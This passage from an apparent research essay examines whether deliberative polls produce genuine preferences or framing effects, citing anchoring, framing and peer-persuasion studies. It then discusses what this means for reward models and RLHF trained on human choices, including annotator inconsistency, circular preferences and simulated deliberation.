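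The digits have nothing to do with the value of a keyboard, but students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay $55.64 for it on average, compared with $16.09 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, because the prices were arbitrary but each person's prices were consistent with one another.

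In their explanation, people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might think an ordinary wine is worth anything from $5 to $30, so she might say yes or no when asked whether she would pay $25. If she happens to say yes, then to be consistent she has to value a better wine at more than $25, and her later answers depend on that chance response. A person who remembered all her earlier choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, but her choices would still not reveal a preference she had before anyone asked.

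Lack of information doesn't explain the effect. In another experiment, 132 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heard an unpleasant 30-second tone. The researchers asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then named the lowest payment they would accept for tones of different lengths. Those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40 cents on average, and those first asked about 50 cents wanted 60 cents. Both groups wanted more money for longer tones, and the difference between the groups persisted through nine rounds of practice.

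In the experiment closest to deliberation, 53 students bid against one another in groups of six to eight and saw everyone's bids. Each group began with a question about either 10 cents or one dollar. For a 60-second tone, the average bid was 67 cents in the 10-cent groups and $2.11 in the one-dollar groups. Bids became more alike within seven of the eight groups, but the 10-cent and one-dollar groups did not converge with each other. Participants were learning from people who had started from the same arbitrary number. Someone who watched only one group might have mistaken its growing agreement on a price for a considered judgement.

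Ariely and colleagues asked 44 students about three different noises, suggesting payments of 10, 50 and then 90 cents to some students and the reverse order to others. Seeing all three amounts only partly undid the influence of the first.

| Suggested payments | Average demand after one suggestion | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, then 90 cents | 33.5 cents | 43.5 cents | 45.3 cents |
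| 90, 50, then 10 cents | 72.8 cents | 63.2 cents | 63.1 cents |

The students who had started with 90 cents still asked for more than the others at the end, even though everyone had by then seen the same three numbers and the most recent one should have had the opposite effect.

People did have some settled views. In an experiment with 90 students, the starting number changed how much they charged to listen to a noise, but not how annoying they ranked it beside events such as missing a bus. They seem to have known how bad the noise was, but not how much money would make up for it. Ruth might likewise be sure that burglary is worse than litter but not know how much tax she would pay to prevent it. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, describes a more extreme case, in which some people who had sampled an experience had no prior sense of whether it was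 good or bad.

These experiments used small samples, mostly drawn from one university, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A social security number is also a poor model of a booklet, since a booklet gives reasons. But the experiments show that orderly answers are weak evidence that people had a preference before they were asked.

### Where a frame can enter

Suppose Ruth spends a weekend discussing crime. If the organisers ask how courts should punish burglars, they direct her to different considerations than if they ask how the town could reduce burglary. If the options are longer sentences and rehabilitation, she can't choose street lighting. The booklet's headings group the facts for her, and the experts choose what counts as success. Her moderator may ask about cost more often than fairness, and the man beside her may describe coming home to a broken window.

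These influences reach different people, so researchers need different comparisons to detect them.

| Source of the frame | Who meets it | Comparison that could reveal its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions and list of options | Participants and controls | Different questions or options for some people |
| Booklet and expert panels | All participants but no controls | Different booklets or panels for some participants |
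| Moderator and fellow participants | Members of one small group | Differences between small groups at one event |

When researchers simply compare participants with controls, they count the influence of the booklet's framing as part of the effect of deliberation. They can't separate the two by comparing small groups at the same event, because every group has read the same booklet.

Surveys taken during an event can at least show when opinions moved. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, analysed answers from 348 participants in EuroPolis, the poll held around the 2009 European elections. They rated how serious a problem immigration was on a scale from 0 to 10, and their average rating was 5.35 in April, 6.12 on arrival in Brussels, 6.57 at the end of the event and 5.97 in August. Nearly two thirds of the rise between April and the end of the event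 came before the first session. The control group averaged 5.6 in both April and August.

By the time they arrived, participants had received briefing materials and knew that the organisers thought immigration worth a three-day meeting. Either could have made the issue seem more serious. News in the intervening weeks may also have contributed, and its effect can't be ruled out because nobody interviewed the control group at that point. The early rise in concern suggests that organisers can frame a public's concerns just by choosing the subject.

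### When discussion removes a frame

The best evidence on whether discussion protects people from framing effects comes from experiments that varied the frame and the group separately. In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson (2003) had people read an article about campaign finance reform in the United States. One version presented the issue as one of free speech, and the other as one of special interests' influence on politics. Some readers then discussed the issue in small groups.

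Discussion did not reduce the framing's effect on opinions in groups where everyone had read the same version, but the effect disappeared in groups that included readers of both versions. It had also worn off when the researchers questioned people again ten days later, so some framing effects may fade without discussion.

In some of this experiment's groups, everyone had read the same material, and in others they had not, but this is different from whether they shared the same politics. A group of left-wing and right-wing participants could disagree all weekend about whether prison is worth the money without anyone asking whether money is the right test.

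Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, studied a stricter kind of frame, in which two descriptions mean exactly the same thing. In the best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people, and one programme would certainly save 200 of them and let the other 400 die. People tend to choose that programme when they read about lives saved, but to gamble on saving everyone when they read about deaths. Almost anyone would consider it a mistake for a preference to depend on wording in this way.

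The framing effect often disappeared when people were shown the rival description or talked with others who had seen it. Discussion was less reliable at preventing the effect when everyone had seen the same description. People with more relevant expertise were also harder to sway.

Participants in a Deliberative Poll fall between these conditions. Like Druckman and Nelson's unmixed groups, they have all read the same booklet, but it contains arguments on several sides, and a random sample brings many points of view. Participants should therefore be fairly well protected against a frame that the booklet or somebody in the room challenges. But if all the materials share an assumption and nobody in Ruth's group questions it, the experiments give no reason to expect discussion to expose it.

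### Arguments from peers

If participants only absorbed the organisers' frame, what other members of their group say should matter little. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, tested peer influence using transcripts from an online Deliberative Poll held in January 2004, before the American presidential primaries. The 264 participants met in 15 small groups for five one-hour discussions and could hear but not see one another.

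Westwood's coders recorded whom each statement addressed and how well the speaker justified it. Speakers gave at least some justification in 89 percent of statements addressed to a particular person, compared with 69 percent of statements addressed to the whole group.

Westwood then counted the justified statements each person received from more liberal and more conservative members. On four issues, including the Iraq war and free trade, each statement from a more liberal peer was associated with a move of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. Statements from more conservative peers were associated with smaller moves in the conservative direction, which were significant on three issues. People who learned more facts did not change their opinions more. Participants did not generally move to the extremes. Of nine opinions, the average person left 4.4 unchanged,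 moved 2.4 towards an extreme and 2.2 towards the middle.

Some of the link between peers' arguments and opinion change would appear even without persuasion. The most conservative member of a group can hear arguments only from people more liberal than she is. If her first answer happened to be more conservative than her real view, her next answer will probably be more liberal, whoever speaks to her. Westwood's main model adjusts for party and for how far each person started from the group's median, but not for which side of the median they started on. Its estimate of persuasion could therefore include shifts that only correct random error in the first answers.

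Goyal and colleagues adjusted for starting opinions in their analysis of a 2021 event with 617 people from American colleges. They used language models to score 6,232 statements for support of the proposal under discussion, examples and anecdotes, and new ideas. If one group's statements were neutral on average and another's were halfway between neutral and supportive, their statistical model predicts that average opinion would rise 0.8 points more in the supportive group, on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who had said nothing about the proposal, the predicted difference is 0.6 points, so the result doesn't come only from speakers who had already changed their minds.

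The association was stronger in groups that gave more examples and anecdotes, but new ideas made no detectable difference. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people adopt well-reasoned arguments, but their score for justification doesn't measure whether the reasoning is good. A story about one burglar who reoffended would count towards the score, and a vivid story is also a common way to frame an issue. The event had no control group, and the booklet might have made some groups more supportive before anyone spoke.

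Peers can also pass on the organisers' frame. If Ruth's neighbour reads in the booklet that prison is expensive and repeats it to her with a good example, the transcript will show one participant persuading another, even though the point came from the organisers. Pressure from socially advantaged members, the most obvious kind of social pressure, seems limited, however. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 2,601 pairs of a discussion group and an issue and found no strong or regular movement towards those members' views.

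### Five explanations that failed at EuroPolis

EuroPolis participants became more favourable to immigration and to action on climate change, the official topics, but also to the European Union itself. On a scale from 0 to 10, their sense of being European rose from 7.11 to 7.53 between April and August, while the control group's rose from 6.76 to 6.83.

Sanders tested five explanations for the changes. People who accept an invitation might be more willing to change their minds. Participants might have learned more, had better discussions, conformed to their small group, or found the briefing, the experts, the politicians or informal conversations especially clarifying. He tested for conformity by checking whether people who began above their group's average moved down and people who began below it moved up.

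Reweighting participants to resemble the controls in gender, education and interest in politics made little difference, which is evidence against self-selection but doesn't rule it out. For the other four explanations, Sanders estimated 64 effects, eight on each of eight attitudes. Only four were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about three, and one of the four went in the wrong direction.

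These tests are weak because they rely on participants' ratings of their own discussions and of the experts' usefulness, and people may not know what changed their minds. With 25 small groups, the study could also have missed moderate differences between good and bad discussions. The main problem is that everyone at EuroPolis attended the same event. If the booklet or the atmosphere had moved all the participants equally, comparing them with one another would have shown no effect, even if it explained the entire change.

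Liberal-minded academics and their collaborators usually organise these events, and Sanders himself suggests that their outlook might affect everyone who attends, although they try hard to be neutral. He thinks the unplanned rise in sympathy for the EU is consistent with this. The rise is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that people enjoyed three days in a good hotel with other Europeans.

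An earlier EU-wide poll, *Tomorrow's Europe*, is evidence against both explanations in their simplest form, because it also brought together people from across the EU but had no similar effect on their attitudes to the EU. Its participants discussed Turkey's possible entry into the EU. Sanders suggests that immigration and climate change are suited to European solutions, while Turkish membership may have drawn attention to the EU's difficulties. If he is right, the choice of topic framed the EU for participants even though the EU itself was not officially under discussion. The earlier poll also measured attitudes to the EU less thoroughly, so it might have missed a change.

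### Whether the polls lean in one direction

If organisers' politics regularly affected results, Deliberative Polls on many subjects should move people in the same direction. *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) looked for this pattern in 65 survey statements on which opinion had changed significantly at polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. Coders who did not know the hypotheses rated how far each statement expressed various values. The researchers correlated these ratings with the change in support for each statement.

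Participants showed no general movement to the left or right. The correlation between how liberal a statement was and the change in support for it was 0.02. This fits the later America in One Room results, where Republicans moved left on immigration and Democrats moved right on some economic proposals.

Cosmopolitan statements, which take a global view of issues and favour cooperation between countries, gained somewhat more support. The correlation was 0.21, so how cosmopolitan a statement was accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in opinion change. The result is significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any shift would favour cosmopolitan statements. Correlations with egalitarian and collectivist values were weaker, and chance could easily explain them.

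The lean was clearer among the 25 statements about matters of fact, such as whether free trade creates jobs, where the correlation was 0.43 for cosmopolitan values and 0.53 for collectivist ones. Gastil and colleagues separated these statements only after seeing their main results, so the figures need confirmation. The data also left out every statement on which opinion had not changed significantly.

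Even a strong lean would not prove that organisers had biased the results. If most people underestimate how many jobs depend on exports, accurate information will make them more cosmopolitan. The absence of a lean also doesn't show that framing is harmless. One booklet might push people left on prisons and another push them right on the minimum wage, and an average over both would look neutral. Gastil and colleagues tested for one political bias running through all the polls, not whether participants in any one poll would have decided differently with another booklet.

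### Moving together or changing places

Averages also can't show whether people reconsidered their views or drifted together. Goyal and colleagues propose to tell these apart by how much deliberation changes people's ranking from least to most supportive, which they call opinion mixing. Suppose three people rate their support for a proposal at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If they all move halfway towards the average, they end at 3.5, 5 and 6.5, in the same order as before. If they end at 6, 5 and 4, their opinions are also closer together, but the sceptic has become the strongest supporter, so someone must have reconsidered.

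To measure this, the researchers compare every pair of participants using Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is the share of pairs who keep their order minus the share who swap. It is 1 if everyone keeps their place and about 0 if the final order is unrelated to the first. It stays at 1 when everyone moves by the same amount or by the same fraction of their distance from the average.

The table gives the results for the 2022 poll on the metaverse and the 2023 poll on generative AI.

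| | 2022 participants | 2022 controls | 2023 participants | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Median τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Pairs who swapped places (from median τ) | 38% | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Questions on which opinions spread out | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

On nearly every question, participants changed places with one another slightly more than controls did. Most of this reshuffling happened without deliberation, and taking part added only about three swapped pairs in every hundred.

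The extra reshuffling could be noise. The controls account for the ordinary inconsistency of people who answer twice, but not for any change deliberation makes to that inconsistency. Participants who found the issue more complicated than they had thought might have answered the second survey less reliably.

By a rough calculation, noise alone could explain the participants' lower correlation if the reliability of their answers fell from 0.45 to 0.32. This assumes that answers are roughly bell-shaped, so that the 2022 values of τ correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.38 for participants and 0.45 for controls. It also assumes that no control really changed their mind, which makes 0.45 the reliability of everyone's first answers. The participants' correlation would then be √(0.45 × 0.32), or 0.38, even if no participant's underlying view had moved relative to the others'.

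But if underlying opinions had not changed, that much noise would have raised the variance of answers by about 39 percent. Instead, the variance fell by 4 percent on the typical question. Noise could explain the whole result only if underlying opinions had also converged by almost a third while everyone kept the same relative position. That is possible, but a mixture of noise and real change is more plausible. If deliberation made answers more reliable, the real change was larger than τ suggests. If the final survey's reliability were 0.60, underlying opinions before and after deliberation would correlate at about 0.73.

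Conformity is harder to rule out because Goyal and colleagues calculate τ across all participants. Suppose Ruth starts at 6 on longer sentences and joins a group that averages 3, while her neighbour starts at 4 and joins a group that averages 7. If Ruth moves down to 4 and her neighbour moves up to 6, they swap places, which counts as mixing even though each has only moved towards their group's average. Calculating τ within each small group would help, since uniform movement towards the group's average doesn't change the order of its members. Participants could attend up to four sessions, so the analysis would have to track who met whom.

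Participants can really reconsider their views and still adopt the framing they are given. If the booklet presents crime mainly as a question of cost, thrifty participants who had supported prison may turn against it, while others who care less about money keep their old view. Participants' order from most to least supportive of prison would then change, for reasons they could explain. The order might have changed differently if the booklet had presented crime mainly as a question of what victims deserve.

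### Two fair booklets

The most direct way to measure the influence of framing is to vary it. Organisers of a Deliberative Poll on crime could give a random half of the small groups a booklet about preventing reoffending, and the other half a booklet about what offenders and victims deserve. Both booklets should contain the same facts and options but differ in which considerations come first and how the facts fit together. Advocates on every side should accept both as fair. Each half would also need its own expert panels, because shared experts would tend to give both halves the same frame.

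All participants would rank the same policies before the event, after reading the booklet and at the end. They would also say what they thought the dispute was about, so researchers would not have to infer it from the rankings.

| | The two halves choose alike | They choose differently |
|---|---|---|
| They see the same dimension | The framing made little difference | The framing changed how people weighed considerations they shared |
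| They see different dimensions | People reached the same choice by different routes | The framing shaped both the issue and the choice |

The middle survey matters because Druckman and Nelson found that a frame can affect people before discussion and lose its effect afterwards. A narrowing gap between the halves during the event would mean that discussion was reducing the booklet's influence, while a widening gap would mean that people were reinforcing what they had all read, as the bidders did with their starting numbers.

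A traditional weekend event would probably have too few participants for this experiment. If 300 people met in groups of twelve, and group membership accounted for 5 percent of the variation in their answers, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more in support for a policy. Under the same assumptions, an online event with as many participants as the 2022 poll could detect a gap as small as 4 to 5 points.

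Some existing research varies the framing of group discussions, but with different aims. Westwood cites work by Price, Nir and Cappella (2005) showing that an issue's framing affects the arguments people make in discussion. Public Agenda's *Beyond Debate* compares framing an issue as a range of approaches with framing it as a two-sided debate. It hypothesizes that a range of approaches leads to more civil, interesting and productive conversations, but this doesn't concern what people choose. Druckman and Nelson did measure opinions, though after a short conversation rather than a weekend with experts. Sanders proposes something very close to the full test, with events that are identical except for the style and outlook of their presentation.

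### When accepting a frame is learning

Even if the two halves ended up with different choices, defenders of deliberation could reply that accepting a good framework is part of learning. Someone who hears for the first time that money spent on prisons is money not spent on police has learned something true, and it would be strange if her opinions stayed the same. Niemeyer and colleagues make a similar point about experts' frameworks. Druckman (2001) reviewed research on framing and concluded that, apart from some isolated cases of incompetence, citizens use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way.

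There is a good argument that not all influence from framing is manipulation. Everyone starts thinking about sentencing with some idea of what it is for, so there is no frame-free preference to compare against. The argument is stronger for some frames than others. A person who switches programmes because a researcher wrote "400 will die" instead of "200 will live" has learned nothing from the change in wording, whereas someone who gives reoffending more weight after reading about it may have learned a great deal.

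But a person needs some idea of the alternatives to accept a framework on reflection. Ruth can't have judged prevention a better guide to sentencing than what offenders deserve if nobody at the event mentioned desert. Her new opinions may be sensible and still depend on which booklet she happened to receive.

Organisers could test this by giving each half of the participants the other booklet after the main event, then holding another discussion and survey. Ariely and colleagues used the same logic with their three suggested payments. If people treat what they are told as information, its order shouldn't matter once they have all of it. If the two halves chose alike after reading both booklets, their earlier differences would look like incomplete learning. If the booklet they had read first still predicted their choices, many of them would be keeping preferences they had acquired by chance.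 Participants need not all agree, since people can have good reasons to weigh prevention against desert differently, but their disagreements should not depend on which booklet they read first.

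## What systems that learn from human preferences gain and risk

A developer could train a preference learner on the answers from Ruth's weekend. If deliberation made those answers less random, the learner would need fewer of them. But if everyone adopted the same slanted framing, the learner would predict with high confidence that people want something they don't, and checking whether they repeat their answers wouldn't reveal the problem. People who judge moral dilemmas or AI output often contradict their own earlier judgements, so there is plenty of randomness for deliberation to reduce. Yet no published study appears to have trained separate learners on answers from before and after deliberation.

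### How a learner turns choices into scores

Most preference learners use the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each option a score, called its utility. If the utility of A exceeds that of B by a gap *g*, the probability that someone chooses A is

1/(1 + exp(−*βg*))

where exp is the exponential function and *β* is a consistency parameter. When *β* is close to zero, people choose almost at random. When it is large, they nearly always choose the option with the higher utility.

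In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask paid annotators which of two answers from a language model is better. The developers fit a reward model that predicts these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Choices can be used to estimate only the product of consistency, *β*, and preference strength, *g*. If deliberation doubles people's consistency, their choices look the same as if their preferences had become twice as strong. A developer who combines answers from before and after deliberation should let *β* differ between them, or the preferences of people who deliberated will look stronger than they are.

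Random noise in people's answers slows learning but doesn't bias what the system learns, because errors in both directions cancel out as answers accumulate. When the gap is small, doubling *β* cuts the number of answers needed to about a quarter.

More data doesn't help with circular choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, if people choose patrols over lighting 73 percent of the time, and lighting over the youth club 73 percent of the time, they must choose patrols over the youth club 88 percent of the time. If they instead choose the youth club over patrols 73 percent of the time, the learner's best fit gives all three options the same score. It then predicts an even split on every pair, although people clearly favor one option in each.

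When a person's preferences change, a system learning from them has no single target. If Ruth prefers patrols to lighting in March, and lighting to patrols just as strongly in June, a system that pools her answers will estimate that she is indifferent, though she was not indifferent in either month. The same even split in answers could also come from guessing or from two groups of people who disagree.

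### Less noise and a shared bias

Suppose better lighting would suit the town more than extra patrols, judged by everything residents would consider relevant if they thought of it, and the utility gap is 1. Before deliberation, residents' consistency is 1, so each picks lighting 73 percent of the time. A learner that follows the majority needs about eleven independent answers to be right with 95 percent probability. If deliberation raises consistency to 2, each resident picks lighting 88 percent of the time, and the learner needs only three answers.

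If the booklet treats safety as a matter of catching criminals and hardly mentions how safe people feel walking home, the gap falls by 1.5 for everyone, from 1 to −0.5, and only 27 percent pick lighting.

| | Gap | Consistency | Choose lighting | Same answer on a retest | Majority of eleven favours lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberation | 1 | 1 | 73% | 61% | 95% |
| After, with less noise | 1 | 2 | 88% | 79% | over 99% |
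| After, with less noise and a shared frame | −0.5 | 2 | 27% | 61% | 5% |

Extra answers now increase the learner's confidence in the wrong option, and with a hundred answers it is almost certain to choose patrols. Greater consistency also does harm here, because 38 percent would still have picked lighting with the same frame and a consistency of only 1.

A retest can't reveal the problem, because agreement between two answers depends on the size of the gap, not its direction. If the frame had shifted the gap by −2 instead, people would have repeated their answers 79 percent of the time, the same rate as without a frame. Similarly, the bidders in Ariely and colleagues' experiments gave orderly prices that depended on an arbitrary starting number.

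The example assumes that one option is better and that the frame hides this. A frame can also correct an earlier bias, in which case deliberation helps twice over. The learner can't distinguish the two cases from the choices alone.

### Retests of moral choices

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as the years of life they stood to gain and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

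In the larger of two studies, the 52 people analyzed departed from their usual choice at most 1 percent of the time on three easy cases and 12 to 14 percent on three contested ones. At that rate, two answers by the same person to a contested case would differ about a fifth of the time, close to the 23 percent that Jenke and King found in ordinary surveys.

Haste doesn't seem to cause the inconsistency. On the contested cases, people took 11 to 14 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice, and 9 to 10 seconds when they didn't. They were least consistent when their other choices implied that the two patients had similar priority, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. That finding is partly circular, since the repeated choices were also used to estimate the priorities. But Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found the same link after leaving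 the repeated cases out of the estimates.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 89 percent for a simulated person who always followed the same rules. More than half of the disagreement could therefore come from fitting each model to only one session's data, and the rest from people answering differently from one session to another.

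Keswani and colleagues followed 404 people through three to five sessions and found that participants changed their answers to the same case 6 to 20 percent of the time. They also trained learners on each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people with unstable answers and shifting models than for people who were stable on both. Part of this error is unavoidable. If someone departs from her usual choice 13 percent of the time, even a perfect model of her preferences would be wrong 13 percent of the time.

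For people whose answers were least stable, errors also tended to grow with time since training. Constant noise wouldn't cause this, so some preferences were probably changing, though tiredness could also have made later answers noisier.

People with more stable answers tended to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the learner should follow their later answers. Or they may have been tired and simplifying to save effort, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons as well.

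### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Developers rarely ask annotators to judge the same AI output twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an exception. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same answer both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better, but this difference could be due to chance because there were so few comparisons.

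The researchers therefore used only the clear preferences to train and test their reward model, which predicted 73 percent of them. If all clear preferences were equally noisy and a 74 percent retest rate were typical, a perfect learner could predict about 85 percent. Deliberation could raise that ceiling. Dropping the slight preferences also raises it, but removes the close calls, which are often where people's values conflict.

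Larger datasets offer indirect evidence. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues searched two for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations, the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of these cases. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 29 percent of pairs of ratings for equivalent requests differed by more than 15 points.

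These inconsistencies didn't cancel out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a warning about averaging everyone's answers, but it also applies to filtering for consistency. Someone who gives every request 100 looks perfectly consistent, so such a filter may favour people with extreme views over people who weigh each case. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that retesting will not reveal when an annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". If a training session teaches all the annotators that reading, their answers will agree, so comparing them will not reveal it either.

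Self-agreement can be high on tasks with clearer answers. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) reports that a person who sorted the same news stories by topic twice had a self-agreement score of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model GPT-4o scored 0.93, but its greater consistency doesn't necessarily make it a better guide to what people want.

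### Circles in feedback data

A researcher can test whether an annotator's preferences are circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) only if the same annotator has compared three answers to the same question, two at a time. Many datasets have only one comparison per question, so direct measurements of circularity in individual annotators are scarce.

AI judges are easier to test. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in 4.7 percent of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. It treats a set of three answers as untestable when the same answer wins the first two comparisons, because the third can't then complete a circle. Random choices would form circles in a quarter of all sets, or a third of the testable ones.

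According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, circular preferences arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Ruth might compare patrols and lighting by how quickly they work, lighting and the youth club by cost, and the youth club and patrols by their effect on teenagers. Discussion could help her apply all three standards to every pair.

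Pooled answers can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent, as the votes of the town's nine residents did. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's preferences only if they contain no such cycle, and that when preferences follow a certain random pattern, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. But real preferences have more in common than random ones, and a cycle among poor answers is harmless if some other answer beats them all. If deliberation brings rankings closer to single-peakedness, it should also make pooled cycles rarer.

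Some developers treat circular preferences as mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, looked for circles that contradicted a trusted reward model and corrected the labels or gave them less weight. But a model that gives each answer a single score can't contain a circle, so this method removes real circles along with errors. Most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wanted to fix their circular choices, which gives the practice some support, but they decided for themselves which choice to change instead of having a reward model determine it.

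The alternative is a learner that can represent cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes one, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a part that fits a ranking and a cyclic part. Its developers tested the first learner on cycles they had built from ratings on several criteria. The test shows that a learner can fit cycles, but not how often they occur in people's considered choices.

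### Learners trained on considered answers

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) comes closest to testing a system trained on deliberated preferences. In its first study, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple farming game was behaving respectfully. A language model guessed which features of the behaviour each person cared about and prompted them to consider whether others mattered too. It then used the whole conversation to predict that person's judgements of new scenes. On a measure where random guessing scores 50 percent, it scored 68 percent, compared with 59 percent for a version without the reflective exchange. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars, and the scores were 65 and 53 percent.

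Participants judged the test scenes only after the conversation, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The learner may have done better partly because those suggestions moved people towards ideas already in its transcript. Also asking for the same judgements before the conversation would have shown how far people moved. Reflection also isn't always the best use of people's time. In the car study, a small neural network trained on 30 plain judgements per person reached 79 percent.

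Researchers can also get cleaner data by teaching people to think the way the learner assumes they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained people to judge behaviour by a particular rule, such as how far it fell short of the best available. Learners built on the same rule then found near-optimal behaviour more often, even when the people had practised on a different task. This works well when researchers know the right answer and can check the result. They have no such check on sentencing policy, where teaching Ruth the learner's rule would mean giving her a frame.

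In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues trained language models on labels that people gave the same texts at two different times. The 25 participants identified techniques of social influence in dialogues, such as attempts to pressure a teenager. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 174 others, then the original 30 again. Models trained on the later labels were slightly better than those trained on the earlier ones at predicting the labels of the texts in between.

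The annotators had practised but not deliberated. After the first round, they also attended a session to clear up misunderstandings. The earliest labels were made before that session, and the later labels and test labels after it. The models may therefore have gained from shared conventions rather than better judgement.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compare the influence of AI systems with that of deliberation. They recruited 4,088 Americans to each talk to one of six language models, three quarters of them about policy proposals and the rest about travel. The 65 proposals came from four earlier Deliberative Polls. Among those who discussed policy, average opinion on each proposal tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the polls. Those who discussed travel showed no sign of this.

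The polls and the conversations produced similar average shifts, but the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the conversations left it about the same. The similar averages may mean that people learned the same relevant facts, or that the models and the polls framed the issues in the same way. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls, since a model could produce the same shifts by quite different means.

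### Simulated deliberation

Developers who use language models to simulate deliberation may get different results from those real people would reach. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated deliberation with a 2017 poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. Three language models each imitated 498 real participants, using their survey records. Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors rose from 57 to 59 percent over the course of the poll. Support in the simulated panels began at 43, 47 and 70 percent, and after three rounds of debate all three had majorities against. Simulated participants who reflected without hearing one another reached similar results.

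Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, applies the Deliberative Reason Index to groups of language models. In this version, the index is 1 minus twice the average difference between a pair of participants' correlation on considerations and their correlation on policies. Groups of five models discussed one of twelve topics from real citizens' forums. The study included 1,980 runs, some without discussion for comparison. The index rose by about 0.029 when the instructions spelled out how to deliberate well, compared with about 0.099 in the human forums. These increases mean that the average difference between the two correlations shrank by about 0.015 for the models and 0.05 for people.

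The models' answers also started out only about a third as far apart as people's, and discussion moved them very slightly further apart, whereas people's answers converged. In a pilot covering only three topics, giving the models different personas based on real participants made their starting views more varied but did not raise the index. The models all date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

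Umbelino and Veri's software can also give the forums' surveys to individual language models. In an earlier study that Flechtner recounts, they compared 54 models with people who had deliberated. The models averaged 0.18 on the index, and the people averaged 0.34. A low score here means that a model connects considerations and policies differently from that group of people, but the model's own answers may still be coherent.

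### The missing comparison

Researchers could test whether deliberation helps a preference learner by training one learner on participants' answers from before a Deliberative Poll and another on their answers from after it, then comparing how well each predicts what the same people choose later. The public data from America in One Room include both sets of answers. But participants' opinions had largely returned to their earlier positions within ten months, so the learner trained on the earlier answers might predict better even if the later answers were better considered.

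A learner could also do well by reproducing the booklet's frame. In a stricter test, researchers would give each half of the participants a different fair booklet and train the learner on one half. If it then predicted the other half's considered choices much less accurately than those of new people who had read the same booklet as the training half, it would have learned the frame along with the preferences.

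### What to record

Most datasets of human feedback record little more than the options and which one the person chose, so a developer who wants to know how deliberation affected people's answers needs a fuller record.

| What to record | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Answers before and after, from participants and a control group | Deliberation from practice and outside events |
| Repeated questions, within a session and weeks apart | Noise from a real change of mind |
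| All three comparisons among some sets of three options | A ranking from a circle |
| Reasons, and how far each counts for or against each option | New values or beliefs from fatigue and guesswork |
| Wording, order of options, briefing materials, experts and small group | A preference from the influence of a frame |

Retests before and after deliberation also let the developer estimate *β* separately for each period, so that they don't mistake steadier answers for stronger preferences. Separating noise from lasting change takes at least three rounds. Repeating every question would be expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated items is informative.

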